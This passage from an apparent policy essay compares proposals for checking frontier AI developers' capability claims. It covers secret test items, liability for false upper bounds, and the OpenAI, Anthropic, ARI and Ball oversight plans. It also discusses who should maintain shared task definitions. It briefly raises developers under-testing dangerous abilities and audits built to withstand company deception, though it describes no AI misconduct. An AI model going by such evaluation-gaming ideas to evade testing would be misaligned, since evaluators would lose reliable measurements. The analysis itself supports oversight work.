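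If the task class were public, the test items were private, and an independent body drew fresh items for each round, a developer could prepare only by improving the system across the whole class. To check upper bounds, the testers would also need to do their own elicitation.

But secret tests are hard to criticise. OpenAI's auditors could establish that many problems in a popular coding benchmark rejected correct solutions because the tasks were open to outsiders. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, as EconoTimes reports. The body could address that concern by releasing each set of items once it retires them, except where the items are dangerous. Outsiders would then find mistakes one round late, which seems acceptable for a claim about bug fixing but less so for one about weapons.

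### Who is liable for a false claim

Someone has to decide what the signer named in the coding agent's file answers for. SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Large developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million, can be fined at most $1 million per violation, or less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

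Under ARI's blueprint, developers face penalties for knowingly making false statements in filings on automated research or for failing to keep the required records. Developers who correct their own errors in good faith are protected, and a truthful disclosure never brings a penalty by itself. These rules encourage candour, but they also reward developers for not looking for dangerous abilities, because a developer can't knowingly make a false statement about an ability it never found. ARI partly covers this gap by having government examiners test the models too.

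Making the signer liable for every false bound would be a mistake. At 95% confidence, an honest company that signs 200 bounds could expect as many as ten to be wrong. Under strict liability, it would sign only claims too weak to be useful, such as "fixes at least 5% of issues".

The signer can reasonably be held responsible, however, for the accuracy of the test record. A court can use logs and witnesses to determine whether the signer ran 300 attacks or ran 6,000 and kept the best 300, whether it released the version it tested, and whether four experts really spent 240 hours. The court could also ask whether the elicitation met the standard of a competent tester, as courts do with other professionals, though it can't establish that no better prompt exists. The signer shouldn't be responsible for changes other people make to the system. If a customer gives the coding agent a web browser,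 the customer should sign for the altered system.

Testers need some liability as well. ARI would relax it while the government examines the same developer in parallel, then tighten it as private examinations become "load-bearing". ARI would never give developers immunity for complying. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by contrast, proposes that the government authorise private bodies to certify developers who choose to join, and in exchange protect those developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. The protection gives developers a reason to join, but it also means that people harmed by the misuse may have no one to sue if a certifier accepts a bad upper bound.

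### The competing plans

The plans differ most in who does the checking and what happens when a developer fails.

| Plan | Who checks | Consequence of failing | How it could use an envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2026 | CAISI before release, plus yearly private audits | CAISI can't block the release | Compare the developer's claims with CAISI's results |
| Anthropic, June to November 2026 | Outside testers, and evaluators inside the company | The government can block or reverse a release | Give the evaluators specific claims to check against internal records |
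| ARI, August 2026 | Government examiners, later joined by accredited private ones | Penalties and, in emergencies, a halt that courts review | Run the checks automatically as part of each examination |
| Ball, 2025 | Private bodies that the government authorises | Loss of certification and of its legal protection | Make a passing file a condition of certification |

Khan sees another weakness in OpenAI's plan. It lets the developer release the model if CAISI misses a deadline, so the requirement depends on CAISI's staffing. Anthropic's June framework resembles aviation regulation. In September, Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, added a commitment to have evaluators inside the company. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called for laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block risky training.

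David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December 2026. The term describes regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. One version of the charge is that costly rules keep out smaller rivals. Khan raises this about OpenAI's plan, comparing its audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it enters the frontier. Whether smaller rivals are kept out depends largely on which developers the rules cover. ARI would cover only developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least $10^{26}$ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A company with that much to spend on training can probably afford an examination.

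The charge has more force when applied to who writes the tests. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would develop its methods with the companies it measures. Khan notes that a body which keeps updating its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party involved, which here is a frontier developer. Public consultation and a stated reason for each change would reduce the danger. A published, machine-checkable threshold would also help, since anyone could see when it changed.

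ARI's plan could make the most direct use of an envelope. It requires developers to express their thresholds "in terms of model behavior or evaluation results", which is already most of an ability claim. It also separates whether a developer follows its own published framework (compliance) from whether that framework is good enough (adequacy). Software could check parts of compliance, but ARI permanently reserves the judgement of adequacy for the government. The quarterly filings on automated research would include figures that a program could recalculate from logs, such as the share of computing devoted to autonomous work and the share of AI outputs that a person examined. A material change would require a new filing within four business days. Regular examinations would be slower and more expensive. With five developers, five areas of risk and two examiners for each, every round would involve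 50 examinations.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from short audits of particular systems to continuous verification meant to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. An envelope could record each claim's level so that customers don't mistake a brief review for a thorough one.

Cotra doubts that the field is ready to audit companies' claims about loss of control, because they are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and would rather have investigators produce new evidence. This is a good reason not to include "won't escape human control" as a checkable claim, but a much weaker reason to delay claims about which branch an agent can write to or how many bugs it fixes.

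### Who would maintain the task vocabulary

All these plans would need shared definitions of tasks, which nobody is responsible for maintaining. ARI's areas of risk, like those on the EU's list, are no more specific than "offensive cyber capability". Two developers could each report a 5% upper bound under that heading after testing different tasks.

Agreeing on definitions takes time. As a warning, Khan cites a 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which four years later still had no settled definition of the incidents it covers. Voluntary standards can move faster. METR (2025) lists two that its staff helped to write. STREAM sets out what companies should disclose to show that their evaluations are rigorous, and so far focuses on chemical and biological weapons. AEF-1 covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluators. These standards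 address how to report and conduct a test, but not which tasks it should include.

For self-driving cars, ISO sets the categories for describing where a car may operate, and an industry association maintains a file format. This is a workable division of labour. For AI, CAISI could plausibly maintain the task classes in the United States, because it can work with classified information about weapons and hacking. Its counterparts in the international network of government evaluators could maintain the same list abroad. Private testers would be a poor choice because they would gain from definitions that suited their own tests, and ARI would give them no part in setting or interpreting standards.

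Developers should be able to propose new task classes, because they often discover new abilities first, but they shouldn't be able to retire a class on which their models look dangerous. Whoever maintains the list of classes has to keep every old version available. Otherwise nobody could check a claim about "published-flaws-v1" once version 2 replaced it.
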